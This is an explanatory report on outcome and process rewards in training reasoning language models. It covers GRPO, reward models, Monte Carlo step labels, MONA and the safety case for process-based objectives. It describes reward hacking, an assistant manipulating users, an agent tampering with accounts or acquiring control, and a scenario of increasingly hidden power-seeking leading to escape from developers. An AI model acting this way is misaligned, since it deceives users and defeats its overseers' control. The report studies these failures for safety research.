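# Outcome rewards and process rewards in training reasoning language models

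## How reasoning models learn from rewards

A reasoning language model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. A process reward is given for intermediate steps. Most of the research comparing the two uses mathematics and programming, because a computer can easily check results in those fields.

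### The policy and its reasoning trace

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning comes from control problems, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room's temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that picks an action for each temperature. At first the policy is close to random, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, the policy changes to heating only a cold room, because doing so led to more reward.

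In a language model the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule for choosing what to write next. Its situation at any moment is the question plus whatever text it has written so far, and its action is to add one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole output $y$ in response to a question $x$ is a product over its tokens:

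$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Training makes an output more likely by changing $\theta$ to increase this product.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. Writing one can greatly affect accuracy. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model with 6 billion parameters on school mathematics. It solved 20.6% of test problems when it wrote out a solution first and 5.2% when it had to give the answer directly. On harder competition problems, however, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, found that models at the time did worse when they generated steps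 before answering. A fluent trace may also contain unsound steps, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes chain-of-thought text as "an interface, not a guarantee of reasoning".

The model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can produce a different trace each time, and often a different answer. Reinforcement learning needs this variation because it can only favour better attempts if some attempts are better than others. Training runs therefore sample several answers to every question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 64 per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the best-known demonstration of training on final answers, used 16.

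### From a reward to a change in the model

A simple update rule, called REINFORCE, shows how a reward acts on the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The left side is the direction to move the parameters. The sum on the right points towards parameters that would make every token of the output more likely. The bracket in front of the sum is the advantage, which is the reward $R$ minus a baseline $b$, an estimate of the reward the model would usually get on that question. The advantage sets how far to move and whether to move towards those parameters or away from them. As Lambert explains, a positive advantage makes the output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing.

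With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a wrong answer would contribute nothing to the update. Subtracting a baseline gives wrong answers a negative weight, so the update makes them less likely. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the baseline also reduces random noise in the update without changing its average direction.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm for language models, gets its baseline by training a second network to predict rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question, scores them all, and compares each answer with the rest of the group:

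$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a model answers one question eight times and gets it right twice. Right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, so the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each right answer's reward is 0.75 above the mean, and each wrong answer's is 0.25 below it. The average squared deviation is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, for each right answer and −0.25/0.433, about −0.58, for each wrong one. The eight advantages sum to zero.

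The advantages depend on how hard the question is for the model. If only one answer in eight is right, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If seven are right, the wrong answer gets −2.65. Rare results, such as a success on a hard question or a failure on an easy one, therefore get the most weight. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Wang and colleagues describe later training recipes that discard such questions. Some of those recipes also skip the division by the standard deviation, on the grounds that it exaggerates the weight of questions that are much too easy or much too hard. Without the division, if a quarter of the answers are right, the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25.

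GRPO usually adds two restraints on how much the model changes. It clips the update, which discourages very large changes in probabilities from a single batch of answers, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the model diverges from a reference copy of itself.

### One number for thousands of tokens

GRPO computes one advantage per answer and assigns it to every token in that answer. In the example, every token of a right answer gets +1.73, including those in false starts, mistakes the model later corrected, and remarks that didn't affect the result. Every token of a wrong answer gets −0.58, even if the answer contains twenty sound steps and one arithmetic mistake. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

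The problem grows with the length of the trace. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts typical traces at about 500 tokens for school-level problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents that use tools over many turns can produce several hundred thousand tokens before receiving a reward. One bad tool call on the third turn then causes every good action after it to receive the same penalty. Zhang calls the uniform advantage "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories".

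Outcome rewards can work because training averages over a very large number of answers. A step that tends to lead to correct results will appear more often in answers with positive advantages than in answers with negative ones, so on balance its probability rises. This is inefficient because it takes many samples to separate useful steps from others that happened to be in the same answer. The main technical argument for process rewards is that a grader that scored each step could in principle identify the useful ones directly.

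### Verifiers and reward models

The reward can come from a verifier, a fixed rule or program that checks a result. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) lists several in current use. One compares the model's answer with the correct answer character by character. Another is a symbolic mathematics tool that recognises equal expressions even when they are written differently. For programming tasks, a test harness runs the code and accepts it only if it passes every test case. A proof checker, which accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof, is also a verifier.

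Three sets of mathematics problems recur in this research, and all have answers that a program can check. GSM8K contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The checking rules still need some care. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues had models put the final answer in a marked box, and wrote checking rules that ignore spaces, accept answers with or without units, and treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number.

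A reward model is a neural network trained to predict how good an output is. Developers use reward models to judge qualities that nobody can write a rule for, such as the helpfulness of advice. Usually, people compare pairs of outputs, and the network learns to give the preferred one a higher score. A reward model can score any text, but its scores are predictions and can be wrong, particularly on text unlike its training examples.

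Verifiers and reward models differ in how they grade, and this difference is separate from the one between outcome and process rewards. A reward model can score a final answer or a single step, and a proof checker can check a whole proof or one line of it.

The literature uses the word "verifier" inconsistently. Cobbe and colleagues used it for neural networks that they had trained to predict whether a solution was correct. *V-STaR* (2024) points out that these are outcome reward models, which agrees with the definitions above. In a borderline case, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* counts a language model among its verifiers when that model is given the correct answer and decides whether another model's answer matches it. Such a judge has a much easier task than an ordinary reward model, but it is still a neural network and can make systematic errors, so the researchers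 had two more judges from different model families regrade part of the results.

Either kind of grader is open to reward hacking, in which a model obtains high reward in a way that the reward's designer did not want. Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts lists, and the verifier tests it on three lists. A program that recognises those lists and prints stored answers would pass every test without being able to sort. If the model happens to write such a program during training, the update makes it more likely to write another. Bista identifies incomplete tests as the standing weakness of rewards for code. Reward models can usually be hacked in more ways, because any kind of text that they overrate earns high reward. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided them on reasoning tasks for this reason.

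### Choosing an answer versus training the model

A grader has two quite different uses, and results from one do not carry over automatically to the other.

One use is to choose among finished answers. In best-of-N selection, an unchanged model writes $N$ answers to a question and the grader's favourite becomes the output:

$$y^* = \underset{y_i \in \{y_1, \ldots, y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x, y_i)$$

Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each GSM8K problem and selected the one a trained grader scored highest. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about as much as they would have expected from a model thirty times the size. Accuracy rose with more samples up to about 400, then began to fall. They explained that a wide enough search eventually finds wrong solutions that the grader scores highly.

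The other use is training, where the grader's scores help update the policy. The updated policy then writes a new batch of answers for the grader to score, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Training places different demands on the grader than best-of-N selection, in which the winning answer is always one that the original model had a reasonable chance of writing. If the grader wrongly rewards an answer even once during training, the policy can learn to produce more like it. The policy can also move towards kinds of text that the grader has never seen.

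Selection also has this problem, as the drop beyond 400 samples shows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimizing too hard for a reward model's score eventually reduced true quality in both selection and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had to move the model further from the original than selection did to produce the same improvement or the same damage.

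A grader can also be good at selecting answers but poor for training, even without reward hacking. Best-of-N selection uses only the order in which the grader ranks the answers, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best one. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs a policy is likely to write, the policy improves extremely slowly, however accurate the ranking. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can train the policy faster. Their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Success at picking better answers is therefore only weak evidence that a step grader would provide a good training signal, and failure in training does not show that it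 is useless for selection.

Between 2024 and 2025, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers produced stronger mathematics and coding models than training on learned scores for each reasoning step. This may mean that rewarding how work is done cannot match rewarding results, or it may reflect the weaknesses of one kind of grader. The difference matters because some AI safety researchers believe that rewarding how work is done gives a model less incentive to seek power. It is also unclear how far the result applies to work that no verifier can check.

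## What counts as an outcome reward and what as a process reward

The distinction between outcome rewards and process rewards leaves a lot open. Two methods can both reward steps and still differ in how the grader makes mistakes and in what they encourage a model to do. Four questions have to be asked separately about any training signal:

- Does the grade cover the final result or each step?
- Is the grader a fixed rule, a learned model or a person?
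- Does the grade for a step depend on what happens after it?
- When a later step earns a reward, does training give earlier steps some of the credit?

Papers on mathematical reasoning usually distinguish the two only by how much of the solution is graded. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024), for example, calls a check on the final answer alone an outcome reward model and a check that includes the proof steps a process reward model, whatever does the checking. AI safety researchers who write about "process-based" training are mostly concerned with how training credits later events.

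The choice of grader is independent of what the grade covers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a system in which a program checks each step against a declaration of the operation's inputs and output. A process reward model (PRM) also grades each step, but it is a neural network that predicts the grade. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) kept the grader the same and changed what the grade covered. They used one large PRM to label training data for smaller reward models, labeling each step in one condition and each solution as a whole in another.

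### How the two reward models learn

To train an outcome reward model (ORM), researchers sample many solutions from a language model and check each final answer. A solution gets the label $y = 1$ if its answer is correct and $y = 0$ if not. The ORM reads the solution and outputs a score $r$ between 0 and 1, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\big[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big]$$

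If the label is 1 and the ORM outputs 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the label is 0, the same output costs about 2.30, so confident mistakes carry a heavy penalty. A PRM has the same kind of loss, with a label $y_i$ and a score $r_i$ for each of the $K$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

Suppose a solution has five steps, the fourth contains an error, and the final answer is wrong. The outcome reward model (ORM) is trained only on a label marking the whole solution as wrong, while the process reward model (PRM) is trained on labels marking steps one to three as right and step four as wrong.

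An ORM can still score every step. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs to predict after each token whether the final answer would be correct, and this eventually worked better than one prediction per solution. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, did the same after each step. In the five-step example, all five steps get the label 0. But the opening steps will also appear in other solutions that end correctly, so over many examples the ORM learns how often solutions that begin this way succeed. Its score after step three estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. In reinforcement learning, such an estimate of future reward is called a value function. Whether a reward model judges steps or predicts results therefore depends on its training labels, not on the form of its output.

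A PRM's step scores can also be combined into one score for the whole solution, which best-of-N selection requires. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) used the lowest step score instead in *Math-Shepherd*. For a solution with ten steps that each score 0.95, multiplication gives 0.60 and the minimum gives 0.95, so multiplication penalizes long solutions more.

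### Step labels from people

Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is hard to automate, and the first large PRM datasets came from human annotators. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a GSM8K problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it as incorrect. After cleaning, the training set had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. Cleaning removed about a fifth of the data, because some annotators disagreed too often with the others and some problems were ambiguous.

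Lightman and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Labellers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Labellers rated any other step negative, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step.

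Both groups treated the position of the first mistake as the important information. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains this convention by noting that what counts as a "correct" step becomes ambiguous after an error. A later step may follow logically from a false one. Lightman and colleagues also wanted a fair comparison with outcome labels. Both kinds of label show that every step is right in a correct solution and that a mistake exists in an incorrect one, but process labels also show where the mistake is.

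The people who provide these labels mostly judge whether a step is valid, but they also partly predict whether it will help the model reach the correct solution. Uesato and colleagues' definition of a major mistake included any step that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Lightman and colleagues asked labellers about progress and gave them the correct final answer, but not a worked solution. Their best scoring method then counted neutral steps as positive, so whether a correct step made progress no longer affected its score. Lambert likewise notes that PRM labels describe whether a step is correct and need not show whether the model is on the right path.

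### Step labels from repeated continuations

Human labels are expensive, and Shao and colleagues replaced them with an automatic procedure. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To measure it, they took a solution up to that step and had a language model, the completer, finish it several times. A program then compared each final answer with the known correct one. Researchers call this Monte Carlo labelling, after the general technique of estimating a quantity by random sampling. With $K$ continuations ending in answers $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ and a correct answer $a^*$, the score for step $t$ is:

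$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\,[a_k = a^*]$$

A step's score is the fraction of continuations from it that reach the correct answer. If the completer continues eight times from a step and six continuations reach that answer, the step scores 6/8, or 0.75.

That fraction is the soft label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes it from the hard label, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none do. The step in the example gets a hard label of 1. Shao and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained their PRM on hard labels.

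Eight samples give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate. If the true rate is 0.75, the soft label has a standard error of about 0.15, so scores of 0.625 and 0.875 are both common. Hard labels often mark a step correct even when most continuations from it would fail. If only one continuation in ten would succeed, the chance that at least one of eight does, and the step is labeled correct, is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%.

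The method also takes a lot of computation, because every step needs its own set of continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by binary search. It starts at the midpoint of a solution that reached a wrong answer. If any continuation from there reaches the correct answer, the algorithm treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. For a solution of sixteen steps with eight continuations at each point tested, the search needs about 32 continuations, where testing every step needs 128. Luo and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million step labels this way without human annotators. The search can put the first error in the wrong place if the completer fails every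 time from a sound beginning or succeeds after an error.

### What a Monte Carlo score measures

Monte Carlo labelling produces an outcome signal for each step, although the literature generally calls it a form of process supervision. Each step's score depends only on whether some final answers were correct, and the procedure never examines the step itself. The score estimates the probability that a particular completer will reach the right answer from that point, which is the expected outcome reward.

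When a step is scored by the share of its continuations that reach the correct answer, an invalid step can score high and a valid one low. Suppose a model has to find 15% of 80 and begins by writing that 10% of 80 is 9, which is false. If six of eight continuations correct the error and arrive at 12, the step still scores 0.75. Conversely, a valid first step on a very hard problem scores 0 if the completer, the model that writes the continuations, never reaches the answer. A stronger completer will recover from more errors and finish more hard problems, so the same step's score changes with the completer even though its validity does not.

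*Reasoning Language Models* (2025) separates reward models, which evaluate a step locally, from value models, which predict long-term success, and observes that the literature often blurs the two. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, divide step labels into "value" labels and "correctness" labels, and describe hybrid reward models that predict each with a separate output. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that a process reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels follows the principles of a value model.

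Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the kind of label matters by training PRMs on different labels and testing them on ProcessBench, where a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The test's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. A PRM trained on 860,000 examples with Monte Carlo labels had an average F1 of 40.1, while one trained on 264,000 examples from PRM800K averaged 56.5. The two training sets contained different solutions, which could explain part of the gap. A cleaner comparison used the same 860,000 solutions but had a language model judge each step, and the PRM trained on those labels scored 46.5. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the examples on which the Monte Carlo labels and the language model agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data remained.

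In easy mathematics the difference is small, since a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the Monte Carlo PRM beat the one trained on human labels, 74.0 to 68.2. On the olympiad problems of OlympiadBench, it scored only 19.4 to the other's 50.7. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found a similar overlap on GSM8K. Their ORM, trained only on final answers, agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps and with final-answer labels on 77%. They suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for the network than working out the answer. They also warned against expecting this in other fields, where bad behaviour can lead to a highly rated result. For instance, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings.

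Monte Carlo scores can still help with credit assignment. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes rewarding each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success, with a separate model writing the continuations used for the estimate. If the chance was 0.5 before a step and 0.75 after it, the step's reward is 0.25. This may assign credit better, but it still rewards steps for getting closer to a correct result.

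### Credit for later rewards

Even if a grader ignores everything that happens after a step, training can make the policy take later events into account. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_i$ at step $i$ to maximise the reward for that step plus the expected rewards for all the later ones:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right]$$

Here $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards. Myopic training keeps only $r_i$.

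Consider an agent that writes a plan and then carries it out, while an overseer grades each step as it happens. Plan A gets a grade of 0.8 and leads to work graded 0.3. Plan B gets 0.6 and leads to work graded 0.9. Without discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning favours plan B because its grades total 1.5, compared with 1.1 for plan A. Myopic training favours plan A because the overseer gave the plan itself a higher grade. The overseer's grades are the same under both methods. Plan B may really be better, in which case myopic training steers the agent away from the better plan. Or plan B may have made the later work look better than it was, in which case ordinary training rewards the agent for setting up a deception.

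Methods that reward each step differ in whether a step also gets credit for later rewards. Shao and colleagues used PPO with a reward at the end of every step, and PPO normally passes later rewards back to earlier actions. Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode when they trained a policy with a PRM. The model generated 96 candidates for the next step, they kept the one the PRM scored highest, and generation continued from there. They then trained the model to imitate the chosen steps, so no step got credit for anything that came later.

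*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combined myopic training with a restriction on the overseer's rewards. The overseer rewards each action according to how useful it seems likely to be, and may take as long as necessary to think about or research the consequences, but the reward may not depend on observing what the action actually leads to. This rules out several ways of producing step labels automatically, such as Monte Carlo labelling, which runs continuations and looks at how they end. In one of the *MONA* experiments, approval based on such continuations brought reward hacking back.

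Myopic training, which passes no reward back to earlier steps, would not by itself stop a policy from optimising for the outcome if each step is graded by a Monte Carlo score. That score estimates how likely a step is to lead to a correct result, so a policy that maximises it at every step still chooses whatever makes a correct result most likely.

### Two meanings of "process-based"

The idea behind *MONA* predates the paper. In 2022, Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* described a spectrum of machine learning systems, from process-based ones, which break tasks into parts people can understand and have their reasoning steps directly supervised, to outcome-based ones, which are optimized end to end for their final results. AI safety researchers took up the process-based approach as a way to avoid rewarding a system for whatever produces good-looking results. An objective of this type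 rewards a step if it looks right to an overseer in advance, regardless of the results that follow. This report calls it a process-based objective to distinguish it from a process reward, which is any reward attached to a step.

The two are easy to confuse. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the safety idea as he learned it from Holden Karnofsky, who had got it mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Byrnes misunderstood Karnofsky at first, and it took a 7,000-word comment thread to clear this up.

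After *MONA* came out, Byrnes asked in an online discussion how it differed from his own description. The paper seemed to him to present the same idea, but it distinguished itself from the "process supervision" of Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues. He had not read those two papers, but he guessed that they covered both the pure idea and a hybrid in which ordinary reinforcement learning still passed rewards between steps, and that they focused on capabilities while *MONA* focused on safety. Rohin Shah, the senior author of *MONA*, replied that this sounded basically right. He confirmed that the idea was the same as in Byrnes's post and said that one purpose of the paper was to distinguish it from other things called process supervision.

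The hybrid describes *Math-Shepherd* better than it describes the earlier papers. Lightman and colleagues trained reward models and used them to select answers. They did not train a policy, so the question of passing rewards back never arose. Uesato and colleagues used one-step episodes, which is close to the pure version.

Another participant asked Shah whether *MONA* simply meant using process-based feedback and no outcome-based feedback. Shah answered that it also meant not propagating rewards backwards in time. He called this "a semi-orthogonal axis", since a developer can use process feedback and still pass rewards back. The main experiments in *MONA* isolated the effect of passing rewards back by giving both training methods identical feedback. But the two choices are not fully independent. If the only reward comes from checking a final answer, training has to pass it back to the earlier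 steps, or the model will learn nothing about them.

### Where common training signals fall

The table below applies the four questions to six training signals. "Later events" means anything after the step in question, including the rest of the model's reasoning.

| Training signal | What the grade covers | Grader during training | Does a step's grade depend on later events? | Does later reward reach earlier steps? |
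|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer checking | Result | Rule | Yes, since steps share the grade of the result | Yes |
| PRM with human labels | Steps | Learned model imitating people | Mostly no | Depends on the algorithm |
| PRM with Monte Carlo labels | Steps | Learned model predicting checked answers | Yes, through estimated success | Depends on the algorithm |
| Preference reward model | Whole response | Learned model imitating people | Yes within the response, usually no beyond it | Yes within the response |
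| Proof checker | Whole proof or single lines | Rule | Yes for whole proofs, no for single lines | Yes for whole proofs, otherwise depends on the algorithm |
| Foresight-only approval, as in *MONA* | Steps | Person, learned model or rule | No | No |

Foresight-only approval is the one method that meets the definition of a process-based objective unconditionally. A process reward model (PRM) with human labels comes close if training is myopic, meaning that each step is optimized only for its own score. It does not come close under ordinary reinforcement learning, because the policy can gain from an early step that makes later steps score better.

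The preference reward model is hard to place because the answer depends on the size of a step. For each pair of a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(R(y^+) - R(y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Compared with the individual sentences, the whole response is a result, and every sentence shares its grade. But in a conversation the response is a single action, and the person comparing the responses normally judges them by reading, without waiting to find out whether the advice worked. At that scale the grade resembles foresight-only approval. It would become an outcome reward if people rated the advice a month after following it.

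The same change of scale affects final-answer checking. For a mathematics problem, the "later events" are just more text and a comparison with a stored answer. An agent that works on a company's accounts for weeks and is rewarded based on the profit at the end also receives an outcome reward. Both rewards belong in the first row of the table, but only the agent's depends on what it has done to the world outside its own reasoning and on how other people and systems respond.

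Proof checkers are also hard to classify, because a checker accepts a complete proof only if every line is valid. A reward for finished proofs is therefore an outcome reward that also guarantees a sound process. If each valid line is rewarded separately, the reward no longer depends on what happens later, but a valid line may do nothing to advance the proof. Lightman and colleagues had a similar problem early in their data collection, when labellers extended solutions one acceptable step at a time. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress.

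Human grading can also blur the distinction between outcome and process rewards. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person rating intermediate steps may judge the steps themselves or rely on how they turned out. Two PRMs with the same architecture and loss function could therefore learn different things, depending on what annotators were told and how much of the later work they could see.

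## The safety case for process-based objectives and the claim that they cannot compete

Whether a step's grade depends on later events matters most when a model acts on the world outside its own reasoning. An agent that runs part of a business for months can raise its final score by doing good work, but also by gaining control over suppliers or the people who keep the accounts. Supporters of process-based objectives want training to stop rewarding that kind of control. Steven Byrnes examined the idea at length in 2023 and accepted much of their argument. He mainly objected that the resulting systems would be too weak to be worth using.

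### Why rewarding results can encourage power-seeking

The safety argument starts from the premise that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, influence, computing power or protection from interference. Instrumental pressure is the resulting incentive to acquire these things, which an agent can have without valuing power for its own sake. A system whose only goal is to sell more shoes still benefits from a larger budget and from managers who cannot switch it off.

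The argument also depends on the premise that, in training, an outcome reward reinforces any means that raised the measured result, including means that nobody would have approved. One of Ought's examples is a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns, so training favours decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns to propose actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand.

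Suppose the outcome-based adviser works for a chain of shops and makes three proposals on different occasions. Renegotiating the delivery contracts adds £1 million to reported profit. Buying the region's only wholesaler, which leaves rival shops dependent on the chain, adds £3 million. Moving this year's costs into next year's accounts adds £4 million to reported profit and nothing to real profit. If training uses the average gain of £2.67 million as its baseline, the advantages are −1.67, +0.33 and +1.33. The update makes the honest saving less likely, the acquisition slightly more likely and the accounting trick much more likely.

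In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes describes how the problem could grow without anyone intending or noticing it. An AI sometimes takes a slightly power-seeking action that its developers overlook. The action helps with the task, so training reinforces it. Over many rounds, the actions become more aggressive, more competent and better hidden, until the AI can escape its developers' control.

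The accounting trick is a small example of tampering with the measure, a problem that particularly worried Ought. Developers cannot write down a long-term objective such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them. They use measurable substitutes instead, which do not fully separate what is good from what only seems good. Ought expected that a capable system would eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that raised its score more easily than doing the job.

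How strongly outcome rewards push a model to acquire money or influence depends on the task. A model answering a competition math problem may find a way to fool the checker, but extra money or influence would not help it find the right answer. The pressure is greater for an agent that can affect many people and is graded long after it acts, because it has more to gain from resources and more time to acquire them.

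### How approval in advance changes the incentive

The remaining premise is that an agent gains nothing from unendorsed means if its reward is settled before those means can work. Paul Christiano set out an early version of the idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He imagined an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The difference from an agent that maximises a measured result $M$ can be written as

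$$a_{\text{outcome}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[M \mid a], \qquad a_{\text{approval}} = \arg\max_a A(a)$$

where $a$ is an action and $A(a)$ is the rating Hugh would give it in advance. Anything an action does to the world can raise $M$, whether or not Hugh foresaw it. An action's effects can raise $A$ only if Hugh expects them and likes them.

An overseer who reads the adviser's three proposals before anyone acts on them might score the delivery contracts 0.8, the wholesaler 0.4 and the accounting trick 0.1. The average is 0.43, so the advantages are +0.37, −0.03 and −0.33. Training now favours the delivery contracts, which are an honest saving. The £4 million that the accounting trick would have added to reported profit does not affect the calculation.

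Uesato and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the assistant that manipulates its users to get better satisfaction ratings. If its actions are rated individually, the assistant can still influence people, but the later change in their preferences no longer adds to the reward for the action that caused it.

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) includes a version that leaves the AI considerable freedom. As Byrnes reconstructs it, the AI thinks for a limited time without access to the internet or people, then proposes a step. For a small fraction of proposals, auditors pause the process and judge how reasonable the step looks before anyone carries it out. The resulting update affects only what the AI did since it completed its previous step. All other proposals go ahead without an audit, so the AI can still do most of its work unattended.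 No training signal passes through a period in which the AI acted on the world and its actions had consequences.

The auditors in this version grade only the AI's proposals, so they do not need to understand its thinking. The AI could brainstorm unreadably for five hours before proposing to send an email. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought went further, proposing to build systems from small parts whose roles people understand and to limit the computation that happens out of sight. They compared this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. To answer whether iron supplements help a particular person, for example, a system might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those with a high risk of bias and combine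 the rest. People can demonstrate and grade each task separately.

Ought also saw a practical advantage in process-based training, which could improve AI at work where results are scarce or take too long to arrive, such as public policy, much theoretical research, and forecasts of a vaccine's effects over decades. Outcome-based training would mostly improve AI at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos.

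Anthropic took up the argument in 2023. Its *Core views on AI safety* compared outcome-oriented learning to trial and error, and process-oriented learning to practising with an expert coach, who may care less about success in a practice round than about better technique. It gave three reasons to expect process-oriented learning to be safer. Human experts would continue to understand the steps an AI follows, because the AI would have to justify them. The AI would earn no reward for succeeding by obscure or harmful means. And overseers, or systems standing in for them, would give negative feedback on individual steps towards acquiring resources or deceiving people.

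Anthropic thought process-oriented learning might be the best way to build safe, understandable AI, even for systems somewhat more capable than people. It was more cautious about the evidence, writing that the approach addressed many safety concerns "at least on a conceptual level". It planned to study the approach's limitations and when mixing process and outcome training becomes unsafe. Process-oriented learning was one of six research directions Anthropic listed, so endorsing it did not commit the company to avoiding outcome rewards.

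### Acquisitive steps, deceptive steps and unintended goals

Anthropic's point about negative feedback assumes that overseers will object to acquisitive steps, but many such steps are normal in business. The owner of the shops might rate the plan to buy the wholesaler 0.9. The three advantages would then be +0.2, +0.3 and −0.5, and training would favour the acquisition most. Approval in advance removes the reward for acquiring things the overseer would refuse, but it still rewards acquiring whatever the overseer considers useful, including money and influence, which overseers find useful for the same reasons agents do.

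A series of purchases can also give an AI more control than anyone would have approved in a single proposal. Auditors who look at one step at a time may miss this unless they are told to consider the total. Even so, an overseer can refuse the next purchase or apply a stricter standard, and the AI then gets no reward for pursuing it. An outcome reward still reinforces a purchase that the overseer would have refused, as long as it raises the final score.

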